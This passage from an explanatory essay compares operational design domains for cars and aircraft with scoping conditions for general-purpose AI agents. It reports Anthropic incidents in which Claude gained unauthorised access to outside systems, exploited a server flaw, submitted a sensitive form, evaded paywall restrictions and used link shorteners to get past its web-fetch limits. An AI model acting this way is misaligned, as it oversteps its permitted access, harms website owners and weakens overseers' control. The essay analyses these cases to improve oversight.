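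EASA is now moving towards less supervised systems. In June 2026 it released a draft, open for consultation until August, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which a human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). Aviation's narrow tasks may therefore contrast less with general-purpose AI, although EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it still expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic" (EASA, 2026).

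### When users choose the task

Unlike the developer of a collision-avoidance network, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything it will be used for. The developer can publish a list of intended uses, but each user decides what to type. Good behaviour also depends on how and where the model is used. Varshney and colleagues describe a hypothetical counselling system that should perhaps emphasise individual therapy in the United States and involve the family more in China. They criticise leading developers for aiming at one set of values in all contexts.

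Varshney and colleagues propose stating the scope of alignment along three dimensions: what knowledge, skills or behaviour it concerns, whether it applies always or only in a particular context, and whether it serves one person, a small group, a community or everyone. For example, a company's rule that staff need approval before booking flights would apply to an assistant at that company but not to every copy of the model. Such a scope is closer to an operational design domain (ODD) with value priorities than to a list of operating conditions. They do not work out how to choose the right scope.

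Detecting an ODD exit is harder still. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the domain people write down differs from the one in which a learned model works. People describe conditions such as fog and rain, while the model processes arrays of numbers, so conditions that are difficult for a person may be easy for the model, and vice versa. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program labels street art on a building as a bus, an error no one could have predicted from a sensible list of weather and road types.

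One proposal is to investigate a trained model to find its actual operating range, then build monitors for the gaps. Its proponents say they do not know how feasible this is. It would be especially difficult for a language model, because developers may retrain it often and people use it for tasks the investigators never considered.

A model may also receive false information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A car can measure rain itself, but Claude's main evidence that it was inside the intended conditions was those instructions. Anthropic discovered three of the incidents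 only when it searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a wider set of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

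In most of these actions, Claude probably gave more weight to completing the task than to respecting the limit. A lack of competence does not explain them, since getting past a restriction takes some skill. The form is a less clear case, because a model might submit one without recognising that the consequences are real.

The shortened links also show a problem that rarely arises with an ordinary driving ODD. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can find a way past a boundary while trying to finish its task. Robotaxis do not look for another way onto the freeway when their company removes freeways from their routes. The people who set an agent's boundary therefore have to consider how the agent might get around it, as well as whether the agent can recognise it.

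Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this works whatever the cause of the fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, after a Claude model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of one test.

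If evaluators cut a model's web access, they learn less about how it behaves on the live web, where many people will use it. Cutting access in evaluations also addresses only part of the problem, since some of the actions in Anthropic's October report occurred during internal use.

### Writing down conditions for an AI agent

Developers already publish some information of this kind. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic stated that its staff used the model heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, and that only certain customers had access. This describes where people were using the model, so it resembles a target operational domain more than an ODD. It is still useful because a judgement that the risk is low under limited release may not hold after general release.

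EASA's September paper suggests questions that would suit AI agents as well as aircraft systems. Authorities should ask which task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, where its intended domain ends, and what people should not use it for. The business that deploys an agent can usually answer these better than the model's developer. For an agent that compares the prices of office supplies, an invented set of answers might be:

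| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare prices of office supplies |
| Websites | Public pages of approved suppliers |
| Actions | Read pages, but submit no forms and place no orders |
| Supervision | An employee approves every purchase |

Suppose an approved supplier shows its prices only to visitors who enter a company name and telephone number. The agent would have to submit a form to see them, so it should stop and ask. Software could enforce this without relying on the agent's judgement by blocking every form, but on many websites that would also block the search box, and an agent that cannot search would be of little use. Permitting only search forms would be more sensible, but something would have to tell them apart from other forms on each page, and that may be the model itself.

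The last row needs more detail too. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and Khlaaf wants assessors to specify what that person should do. An employee who sees only the final price can reject an expensive order but cannot tell whether the agent bypassed a restriction to find a cheap one.
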